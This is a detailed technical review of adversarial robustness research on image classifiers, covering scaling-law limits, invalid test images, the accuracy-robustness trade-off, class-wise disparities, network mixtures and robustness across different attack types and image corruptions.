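If robust learning is short of data, generated images should help, and they do. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to predict how far this can go. They adversarially trained eight sizes of convolutional network, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on between 5 and 100 million generated images in the style of CIFAR-10. The images came from seven generators of different quality. The networks saw nearly every image only once, so each additional image was new to them. To the results they fitted the formula

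L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where L is the test loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the training set grows. E is the loss that remains however large both become. B and E also depend on the quality of the images, which the study measured by FID, a score that is 0 when generated images have the same statistics as real ones. At an FID of 0, the fitted values were A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. A straight line fitted to the same experiments converts the loss to accuracy under PGD:

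accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L

Their best network had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, including some repeats. The best generator had an FID of 1.65, which raises E to 0.561. The network term is 0.059 and the data term is 0.075, so the total loss is 0.695 and the predicted accuracy is 73.6%. The network scored 73.71% under AutoAttack, which usually gives a result about one point lower than the PGD test in the formula. This was about three points above the previous record.

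The formula also implies that further progress will be slow. Halving the data term takes about 20 times as many images. With an unlimited network and unlimited images, accuracy would level off at about 84% if the images came from the best generator and about 90% if they were perfect. Bartoldson and colleagues also put human accuracy at about 90%. They estimate that matching it would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 700 million times the roughly 1.4 × 10²¹ that their best network took. This would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

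However, the plateau is extrapolated far beyond the best measured accuracies, which were in the low seventies, and the linear relationship between loss and accuracy may not hold up to 90%. A second formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to their experiments has a minimum loss of 0.52, which corresponds to about 87% accuracy on the same line. The constants also describe one training method and one family of networks, so a better method could have a different limit.

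Developments since then fit the prediction of slow progress. The CIFAR-10 record has risen by less than two points, and the vision transformer of Wu and colleagues reached 74.97% with a different design. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. On average, a tenfold increase in data reduced the success rate of attacks by 3.2%, and a tenfold increase in model size reduced it by 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected images were more robust than others trained on far larger collections. Because the models also differ in their training methods, the comparison does not directly test the formula by Bartoldson and colleagues, but it also suggests that quantity alone brings limited gains.

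### Test images that no longer match their label

The limit of 8/255 is meant to leave the correct label unchanged, but CIFAR-10 images are so small that a change within the limit can make some horses look like dogs. A classifier that labels such an image "dog" counts as wrong, although most people would choose the same label.

Bartoldson and colleagues checked how often this happens in the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions at their own pace and rated their confidence in each label as low or high. They then did the same for the clean versions. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked images.

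The three people were right on about 64% of the attacked images on average, and GPT-4 on 44%. To estimate human accuracy on the whole test set, the researchers assumed that people would get the other 7,371 images right, as the network had. That gives 90.46% for people, and the same assumption gives 85.31% for GPT-4.

They then counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four judges had labelled it correctly, or if one person had done so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. The researchers call these images deceptive. The rest are ambiguous and show no clear object. Without the invalid images, the network's score becomes

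7,371 ÷ (10,000 − 727) = 7,371 ÷ 9,273 = 79.49%

| | All 10,000 images | The 9,273 valid images |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimate) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

Invalid images account for 28% of the network's errors. But removing them raises the network's score and the estimated score for people by about the same amount, so the gap stays at about 17 points. The network still fails on 1,902 images that count as recognisable.

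The exact numbers depend on only three judges, all from the team that ran the study, and a single confident answer could decide whether an image was valid. The judges also mislabelled more than a tenth of the clean versions, and the network gets 632 test images wrong without any attack, so some of the 727 invalid images may have been hard to recognise from the start. Nobody checked the 7,371 images that the network got right. If some of those were also invalid, 79.49% is slightly too high, and so is the estimate for people. AutoAttack adapts its changes to the network it attacks, so another network would produce a different set of invalid images. Bartoldson and colleagues put some of their images in an online quiz so that more people could judge them.

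The predicted plateau and the human estimate are both near 90%, which the researchers take as evidence for a real limit. The match could partly be a coincidence, because both numbers are uncertain. Still, the basic finding is hard to dispute, because anyone can look at the pictures. The same problem can affect training. In one example, the ten-step attack used in adversarial training made a horse look partly like a dog, and the network still had to learn the label "horse". It is unknown how often this happens.

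### The region a network accepts as a class

Invalid images do not explain most of the errors. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose that networks accept far too many images as members of each class. They study the perceptual manifold of each class, which they define as the set of all possible images to which a network gives that class a probability above 90%. For the class "cat", it includes both photographs of cats and patterns of noise, as long as the network labels them "cat" with that much confidence.

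To sample this set, they start from random noise and repeatedly change the pixels in the direction that raises the probability of the class, until it passes 90%. They then measure in how many directions the samples vary. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the samples' principal components, the participation ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Samples that vary equally in two directions and in no others have a ratio of 2. If the two variances are 9 and 1, the ratio is about 1.2, because one direction dominates. The study compared the samples with real photographs of the same class:

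| Network | Pixel values per image | Ratio for photographs of one class | Ratio for images the network accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 10 | about 250 |
| Ordinary ImageNet network (ResNet-50) | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | 10 or 11 | about 2,650 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 |

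A second measure of dimension, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave about 20 for CIFAR-10 photographs and at least 500 for the ordinary network. This measure underestimates high dimensions unless it has a huge number of samples.

The CLIP model learned to match pictures with captions, so the researchers collected images that it scored at least 0.6 for similarity to a caption. The results were about the same for "a photo of a bedroom" and a string of random letters, and the samples for both looked like noise. However, real photographs usually score only about 0.3, so the set of images scoring at least 0.6 may contain hardly any of them.

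The link to adversarial examples is distance. The more directions a set extends in, the closer it tends to be to any given image. Salvatore and colleagues modelled the set as a *d*-dimensional ellipsoid in a space of D pixel values, each between 0 and 1. The expected squared distance from a random image is approximately

(D − d) / 6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the typical radius of the ellipsoid. The first term counts the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, each of which adds 1/6 on average. For CIFAR-10 it is about 509 if *d* is 20, but only 2 if *d* is 3,060. The second term is the remaining distance along the directions that the ellipsoid does extend in. By their figures, the total falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one that extends in every direction.

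This makes the idea plausible but does not show that attacks will succeed. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a squared distance of only about 3, so even a set at a squared distance of 50 would be well out of an attacker's reach.

The stronger evidence comes from 18 CIFAR-10 networks, nearly all from RobustBench, with robust accuracies from zero to over 70%. The more robust networks accepted sets of lower dimension, and the search had to move further from the starting noise to reach them. The same pattern appeared on ImageNet. For most networks, the accepted samples looked like noise. For one network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the classes with the lowest dimensions produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, with ratios between 80 and 140. For a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, the ratios ran from about 1,400 to 3,000 and none of the samples were recognisable.

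The two measurements are not fully independent, though. Random noise varies almost equally in all 3,072 directions. If a small change makes a network confident, the samples keep most of that variation and therefore have a high ratio. A short distance and a high dimension may thus both partly reflect how easily the network becomes confident about noise. The 90% threshold also affects the networks differently. Ordinary networks often assign 95% confidence or more to CIFAR-10 test images that they classify correctly, but robust networks typically assign only 60% to 70%, so many ordinary photographs fall outside their sets. This lower confidence could explain part of the fall in dimension. The search also failed for one class in each of two networks, including the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues.

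Salvatore and colleagues argue that robustness requires the set of images a network accepts as a class to have a much lower dimension, but their results are correlations. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to reduce this dimension, and adversarial training might lower it as a side effect of making the network robust. Training a network to reject noise and then attacking it would test the claim more directly. The account does fit well with the evidence on training data. They suggest that generated training images help by bringing the accepted set closer to the real images of a class. If so, the shortage of examples would be one reason these sets are so large.

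## What new errors does adversarial training cause on ordinary images?

Adversarially trained networks usually mislabel more unaltered images than ordinary networks do. Papers on robustness rarely show how many more, because they tend to compare a new robust network only with earlier robust ones. *VanillaBench* compares all 186 robust models in RobustBench's four rankings with ordinary networks.

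### The size of the loss

The answer depends heavily on which ordinary models one compares with. The gaps below are averages, in percentage points of clean accuracy:

| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Gap to the best ordinary model | Gap to the median ordinary model | Gap to an ordinary model of the same or similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 |
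| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

The best ordinary models often have different designs and far more training data than robust models, so robustness training accounts for only part of the accuracy gap between them. The last column comes closest to isolating that part. On CIFAR-10, the typical matched network is 96.0% accurate, which means 400 errors on the 10,000 test images. A network that scores 7.6 points lower makes about 1,160 errors.

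Only 90 of the models can be compared with an ordinary network of the same design. For another 94, the benchmark uses an ordinary network of a related design. For example, it compares WideResNet-70-16 with the smaller WideResNet-40-8, which scores 95.34% on CIFAR-10. Using a smaller network for comparison probably makes the accuracy loss look too small. For the models with exact matches, the average gaps are 7.9 and 4.0 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

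The large change on CIFAR-100 probably comes from a mistake in the benchmark. The benchmark lists the most robust CIFAR-100 network, which has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, as 20.21 points below its proxy. The proxy's accuracy would then be 95.34%, which is exactly WideResNet-40-8's accuracy on CIFAR-10. The benchmark lists only 80.75% for a similar network on CIFAR-100. The gap of 14.0 points is therefore more believable than 17.5, although it is based on only ten models.

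These averages include models from as early as 2018. The most robust CIFAR-10 network scores 93.6%, only 2.4 points below the typical matched baseline.

### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

Some of this loss might be unavoidable. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each example belongs to class +1 or −1 and has one strong feature and *d* weak ones. The strong feature equals the class 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each weak feature averages η in one class and −η in the other, with a standard deviation of 1.

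Suppose *d* is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. The mean of all 10,000 has an expected value of 0.03 and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is almost always right. An attacker who can change every feature by 2η, or 0.06, can shift that expected value to −0.03. The same attack moves the strong feature only from 1 to 0.94, so its sign doesn't change.

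| What the classifier uses | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| The mean of the weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| The strong feature | 95% | 95% |

Combining the features does not avoid the conflict. Take an example from class +1 whose strong feature is right, and let the attacker reverse its weak features. It now looks just like an unaltered example from class −1 whose strong feature happens to be wrong, so a classifier must give both the same label. The label −1 is right for the unaltered example and wrong for the attacked one, and attacked examples of this kind are 19 times as common (95% against 5%). In general, if the strong feature is right with probability *p* and clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

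robust accuracy ≤ δ · *p* / (1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. More training data would not raise these limits, because they apply even to a classifier that knows the exact probabilities.

### Does the conflict exist in photographs?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that it does not. The classes overlap in the task above, so the researchers measured how close images of different classes come to each other in real datasets. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes differ by 54 brightness steps at some pixel value, while the attack budget is 8. After setting aside a few duplicates and very noisy images, they found that the smallest distance in each of the four datasets was at least three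 times the usual budget.

If classes are this far apart, the simple rule of choosing the class that contains the nearest image is both accurate and robust. An attack of 8 steps leaves a picture within 8 steps of its own class and at least 46 steps from any other.

However, the rule requires every possible image of each class, and a training set contains very few of them. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is also only the largest of the 3,072 differences between their pixel values, so images can be far apart by this measure and still look alike. Even if a robust classifier exists, it may be impossible to learn from the available data, as in Prach and Lampert's constructed example.

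A better test is whether the loss of clean accuracy shrinks as the training data grow. According to *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, it does on CIFAR-10. Tsipras and colleagues had earlier seemed to find the opposite. With few training images, adversarial training could even improve clean accuracy, and the loss appeared only as they added more. A proof by Min and colleagues, cited in the 2020 paper, shows how these results can both be true. In a simple model with weak attacks, the loss first grows with more data and then disappears. It remains if the attacks are strong enough to change the correct label.

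Training on extra examples can make a classifier worse on clean data even when the examples are correctly labelled. The 2020 paper explains this with linear regression. Suppose the true rule is y = x₁, and a learner with no information about x₁ or x₂ gives both a weight of zero. It then sees one correct example, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and y = 1. The smallest weights that fit this example are 0.5 and 0.5. If x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated and average zero, with variances of 1 and 10, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75. Most of the new error comes from the weight on x₂, which has no effect on y but varies widely. Enough further examples would correct the weights.

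Extra images do not even need human labels. In robust self-training, an ordinary network labels the new images, and a second network then undergoes adversarial training on both the old and the new ones. The 2020 paper tested this with 500,000 extra images and the same network design throughout:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
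| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary, with extra images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with extra images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The extra images reduced the loss in clean accuracy from 7.9 points to 4.6. The ordinary network also improves with them, so comparing the last row with the first understates the loss as 3.4 points.

Training methods also affect accuracy on ordinary images. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, to TRADES. On the house-number dataset SVHN, this raised clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. An ordinary network with dropout had a clean accuracy of 96.66%. On CIFAR-10, adding dropout to TRADES raised clean accuracy by less than a percentage point.

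Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, studied training images that a network classifies correctly but can be made to misclassify by an attack with a tenth of the usual budget. Weakening the training attacks on these images hardly changed robustness, and choosing a suitable attack strength improved clean accuracy. Weakening the attacks on all the other images made the network much less robust. Standard adversarial training therefore seems to lose some clean accuracy for almost no gain in robustness.

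*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trained networks at a range of budgets, including zero. A network of the same design as those in the table above reached 94.19% accuracy on clean images and 48.27% under attack at 8/255. Training more often on clean images raised clean accuracy to 94.56% and lowered accuracy under attack to 46.63%. The loss in clean accuracy looks much smaller than with standard adversarial training, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different test setups.

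Most of the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to come from limited data and current training methods. Some of it is probably unavoidable, because a robust classifier has to ignore faint but useful patterns, and a change of 8/255 can make some images look like another class. Nobody has measured the size of this unavoidable part, and it could well be larger on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of equally small images.

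### Some classes lose much more than others

The average also hides large differences between classes. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, compared the errors of two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in every class:

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error, ordinary training | 11.3% | 10.0% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Clean error, adversarial training | 34.8% | 26.9% | 6.1% | 6.4% |
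| Error under PGD, adversarial training | 82.7% | 66.4% | 34.3% | 40.8% |

Out of 1,000 ordinary test images per class, adversarial training makes the network mislabel 235 more cats but only 43 more cars. Cats also gain the least protection, as the network still mislabels more than four in five of them under attack.

Xu and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes hard classes even harder. But the error roughly triples for both cats and cars, so a general loss of accuracy could explain much of the wider gap between the two classes.

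An analysis of two bell-shaped classes, one more spread out than the other, shows that adversarial training can favour easy classes by itself. In one example, the centres are at (2, 2) and (−2, −2), the variances are 2 and 1, and an attacker can move each coordinate by 0.5. Training against the attack moves the best straight boundary towards the spread-out class. The clean error rises from 1.1% to 1.5% for that class and falls from 0.8% to 0.5% for the compact one. The effect is small, and on CIFAR-10 the easy classes got worse too, so it cannot be the whole explanation. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) attributes part of the difference to classes that have similar features and are therefore easy to confuse.

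Xu and colleagues also tried to reduce the disparity. Giving more weight to classes with high errors cut the worst class's clean error by about a third, to 22.5%, and raised the average clean error from 15.5% to 16.0%. It did less for robustness. When they also trained the weak classes against larger perturbations, the worst class's error under attack fell to 69.5%, but the average clean error rose to 17.0%.

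Gaps in robust accuracy between classes have persisted in later work. *GF-Score* (2026), which proposes a way to measure them, notes that they can exceed 30 points. In the comparison in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025), one method averages 23.80% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 1.60% on its worst classes.

### Combining a robust and an ordinary network

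Training has not removed the trade-off, which *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes as hard to handle. An alternative is to run a robust and an ordinary network on the same image and average their probabilities. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that robust networks tend to be much more confident when right than when wrong, even under attack.

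Suppose a mixture averages the probabilities from an ordinary network, with a weight of 0.2, and a robust network, with a weight of 0.8, and the ordinary network puts all its probability on one class. On a clean picture of a cat, the ordinary network outputs "cat", while the robust one wrongly gives "dog" 45% and "cat" 40%. The mixture gives "cat" 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.52 and "dog" 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36, so it classifies the picture correctly. Under attack, the ordinary network switches to "dog", but the robust one gives "cat" 70% and "dog" 15%, so the mixture still favors "cat", by 0.56 to 0.32. With these weights, the ordinary network can't change the result when the robust network's top class leads by more than 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 25 percentage points.

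MixedNUTS also adjusts the robust network's scores so that its confident answers count for more and its hesitant ones for less. This requires setting a few numbers on a small set of images, but no further training of either network. The results, with clean accuracy first and accuracy under AutoAttack second, were:

| Dataset | Robust network | Mixture | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.27% / 71.07% | 95.19% / 69.71% | 98.50% / 0% |
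| CIFAR-100 | 75.22% / 42.67% | 83.08% / 41.80% | 91.38% / 0% |
| ImageNet | 78.92% / 59.56% | 81.48% / 58.50% | 86.18% / 0% |

The mixture recovers about half of the gap in clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and a little over a third on the other two datasets, while losing about one point of robust accuracy. The ordinary networks had been trained on large extra image collections, so some of the gain comes from more data. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) instead trains a third network to choose the mixing weights for each image. On CIFAR-100, this gave higher clean accuracy (85.21%) but lower robust accuracy (38.72%).

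Forcing the ordinary network to put all its probability on one class blocks the gradient, so Bai and colleagues attacked the mixture through a smooth substitute. Their attack also bypassed the score adjustment, which lowered the measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 42.97% to 41.80%. A better attack might lower it further. Running both networks takes about 25% more computation per image than running the robust network alone on CIFAR-10, and twice as much on ImageNet.

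## Does robustness to one kind of change carry over to others?

A network trained against one kind of attack usually withstands similar attacks fairly well, but it can fail almost completely against a different kind. Kang, Sun and colleagues tested the ImageNet defences of the time on attacks that were absent from training and found that the defences gave little protection (*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, 2019).

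Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 against one attack each and then tested every network on the same four attacks. Two of them were the usual ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks, with budgets of 8/255 and 1. The spatial attack shifts pixels by small distances, which bends the outlines in a picture, and the colour attack recolours it slightly. The last column gives the union accuracy, which is the share of images that a network gets right under every attack in the set:

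| Attack in training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Spatial | Colour | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
| ℓ2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% |
| Spatial | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| Colour | 93.4% | 8.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 65.0% | 0.0% |

Training on ℓ∞ changes helps a lot against the colour attack, probably because a slight recolouring is also a small change to many pixel values. The same training barely helps against the spatial attack.

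*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. To adjust for differences in difficulty, it scored each network by dividing its accuracy on an attack by that of a ResNet-18 trained on that attack. The best network averaged 68% across all 180 combinations, but every network scored 3.3% or less on at least one. Spatial attacks were generally the hardest. Training on a million generated images raised the average score of one type of network but hardly changed its worst score.

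Testing a model only on the norm it was trained on can therefore be misleading. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench models on several norms, and their worst-case robust accuracy was on average 23.5 points below their ℓ∞ accuracy. The ℓ∞-trained models were weakest on the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. A common ℓ1 budget for CIFAR-10 is 12 (*S2O*, 2026), which is enough to turn four black pixels white.

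### Why an ℓ∞ limit misses other changes

The usual ℓ∞ budget excludes ℓ2 changes concentrated on a small part of the image. In CIFAR-10, a change of ℓ2 length 1 fits within the ℓ∞ limit only if it is spread over at least 1,017 of the image's 3,072 values. To include every such change, the ℓ∞ budget would have to span the full brightness range, which would let an attacker replace the whole image.

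Training against ℓ∞ changes also does not push a network to resist changes concentrated in a small number of pixels. Suppose one linear classifier gives 100 pixel values a weight of 1, and another gives 2,500 values a weight of 0.04. The absolute weights add up to 100 in both cases, so an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 can move either score by 3.1. An ℓ2 attack of length 1 can move the score by the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which is 10 for the first classifier and 2 for the second. The first is therefore five times as sensitive to the ℓ2 attack, although both are equally sensitive to the ℓ∞ attack.

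Shifting a picture sideways creates an even larger mismatch. Where an area of brightness 50 meets one of brightness 200, a one-pixel shift that people hardly notice changes values along the edge by 150 steps, almost 19 times the ℓ∞ budget.

A patch attack can change the pixels in a small area of an image by any amount. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels covers 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image but can change it by up to 8.7 in ℓ2 distance. People see the patch and still recognise the object.

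### Training on several attacks, or on perceived distance

An obvious remedy is to train on all four attacks. For each image, training can average the losses from the attacks or use only the attack that raises the loss most. Laidlaw and colleagues tried both methods. They also tried picking one attack at random for each step, which gave a union accuracy of only 0.7%.

Their own method, perceptual adversarial training, replaces the norm with a distance called LPIPS that follows human judgement more closely. A neural network processes both images, and the distance is the ℓ2 length of the difference between its rescaled internal activations, φ:

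d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

Training then looks for the worst image within a set distance d of the original. To check the measure, Laidlaw and colleagues showed crowd workers an original and an attacked image for one second each and asked whether they differed. When an AlexNet supplied the activations, the average distance for an attack had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed it. During training, the activations can come from such an AlexNet or from the classifier itself:

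| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Spatial | Colour | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four attacks, average loss | 86.8% | 39.9% | 39.6% | 20.3% | 64.8% | 14.7% |
| Four attacks, highest loss | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% |
| Perceptual, classifier's own activations | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet's activations | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% |

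Perceptual training matched or beat the other methods on all four attacks together, although it trained on none of them and took a quarter of the time. With AlexNet's activations, however, clean accuracy was 15 points lower than after ℓ∞ training, and ℓ∞ robustness was 28.7% rather than 49.0%. An attack that searches directly within the LPIPS limit lowered this network's accuracy to 9.8%.

Union accuracy remains low in recent work. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), which combines several specialised networks, reports 18.23% over the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.86% for the better of two earlier methods. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the figures are 39.65% and 37.52%.

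Training on one attack can reduce robustness to another. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) started from an ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 network, trained it for three more passes on each of 21 attacks separately, and measured the effect on the others. Some attacks conflicted in this way, and training on one pixel attack even reduced robustness to that same attack. Three passes may be too few to show what longer training would do.

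Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, tried to make a network robust to new attacks without losing its robustness to earlier ones. They proved that the gap between a network's losses under two attacks is limited by how far each attack can move the network's class scores. If neither attack can move the scores far, both losses must stay close to the loss on clean images. They therefore penalised large changes in the scores, both in the first round of training and when adding attacks. This raised union accuracy over ℓ2, spatial and colour attacks by 5.48 points.

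### Noise, blur, fog and contrast

Images also change without an attacker, for example through fog, camera shake or file compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) simulate such corruptions in two benchmarks, ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C. Each applies 15 main types of noise, blur, weather and digital damage to the ordinary test images, at five levels of severity.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with one trained on noisy images and one trained adversarially. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five levels for some of the corruptions:

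| Corruption | Ordinary | Trained on noise | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 82.1% |
| Defocus blur | 84.6% | 83.7% | 83.6% |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 92.4% | 87.1% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% |
| Average of all corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% |

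Adversarial training helped greatly with noise and some kinds of blur, but lowered accuracy on foggy images by 17 points. Lower accuracy on clean images explains only about half of that loss.

The evidence on contrast is less clear. The adversarially trained network was 5 points less accurate than the ordinary one on low-contrast images, but it was already 9 points less accurate on clean images. Ford and colleagues (2019), cited by Yin and colleagues, found that adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29% at the most severe level of contrast change.

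Whether adversarial training helps overall depends on the scoring. It raised average accuracy by almost 4 points, but made errors 8% worse on the benchmark's usual score, which divides a network's error on each corruption by the ordinary network's error and averages the ratios. The score got worse because large relative increases on easy corruptions count heavily. For brightness, the error rose from 5.1% to 13.0%, a ratio of 2.6.

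Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by frequency. An image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are broad changes in brightness, and high frequencies are fine detail. Noise adds a lot of fine detail and blur removes it, while fog and reduced contrast mostly alter the broad patterns. To test this explanation, they added single wave patterns, each with an ℓ2 length of 4, to 1,000 test images. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network made far fewer errors at high frequencies and slightly more at the lowest ones. With stronger noise confined to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two networks.

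Adversarial training therefore seems to make a network rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns, which fog disturbs. Attacks on the ordinary network contained more high frequencies than natural images do, while attacks on the adversarially trained network had a similar mix of frequencies to natural images.

Frequency does not fully explain when robustness carries over. Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same frequencies as fog, and its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because natural images carry most of their content in the low frequencies. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) likewise describes robustness to low-frequency corruptions as the harder problem. Yet a network trained with AutoAugment, a mixture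 of ordinary image alterations, reached about 95% accuracy on both fog and contrast corruptions, even when the mixture left out brightness and contrast alterations.

### Errors in noise and adversarial examples

Ford and colleagues argue that adversarial examples are a natural consequence of errors in noise. The geometry is simplest if the boundary between two classes is flat near an image. If noise with standard deviation σ causes an error with probability μ, the nearest error is at an ℓ2 distance of

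−σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance is 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.5 away from the original, so a network can label 99% of the noisy copies correctly and still have an adversarial example 24 times closer. Reducing the error rate to one in 100,000 increases the distance only to 0.43.

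Adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from the image, which also reduces errors on noisy versions of it. Training on noise can remove nearly all of those errors while moving the boundary only slightly. This would explain why adversarial training protects against noise better than training on noise protects against adversarial examples.

The same asymmetry appears with methods designed for corruptions. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested CARD-Deck, the leading entry on RobustBench's list for common corruptions. CARD-Deck correctly classified 83.5% of corrupted and otherwise shifted CIFAR-10 images, compared with 64.6% for an adversarially trained ResNet-18. Under an ℓ∞ attack on the ordinary test images, CARD-Deck's accuracy was 1.0% and the ResNet-18's was 49.4%.

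### Comparing hundreds of networks

Li and colleagues examined 706 robust networks, including 519 they had trained themselves. They attacked corrupted and newly collected test images at each network's usual budget, and ran six unfamiliar attacks on the original test images. Two were ℓp attacks, one with a larger budget in the trained norm and one in a different norm. The other four were a spatial attack, a colour attack and two attacks that used LPIPS.

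| | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | ImageNet, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss of robust accuracy on shifted images | 18 points | 20 points | 27 points |
| Average loss under unfamiliar attacks | 18 points | 42 points | 22 points |
| Predicted ceiling on shifted images | 66% | 71% | 43% |
| Predicted ceiling under unfamiliar attacks | 52% | 35% | 52% |

For most types of shifted images, robust accuracy on the ordinary test set closely predicted robust accuracy on the shifted images, with a straight line accounting for more than 90% of the variation between networks. It still accounted for over 70% when the attack had a larger budget or a different norm. For CIFAR-10 networks trained on ℓ∞ attacks, however, it accounted for almost none of the variation under the spatial attack and the stronger LPIPS attack. For these networks, robustness to ℓ∞ changes is therefore a poor predictor of robustness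 to bent outlines.

Li and colleagues obtained the ceilings by extending these lines to a network with 100% robust accuracy on the ordinary test set. For fog on ImageNet, a network that gains 10 points of robust accuracy on ordinary images gains only about 1 point on foggy ones. The ceilings are rough because the best CIFAR-10 network they tested scored only 70.7% on the ordinary test set, and networks trained with a new method might not follow the same lines.

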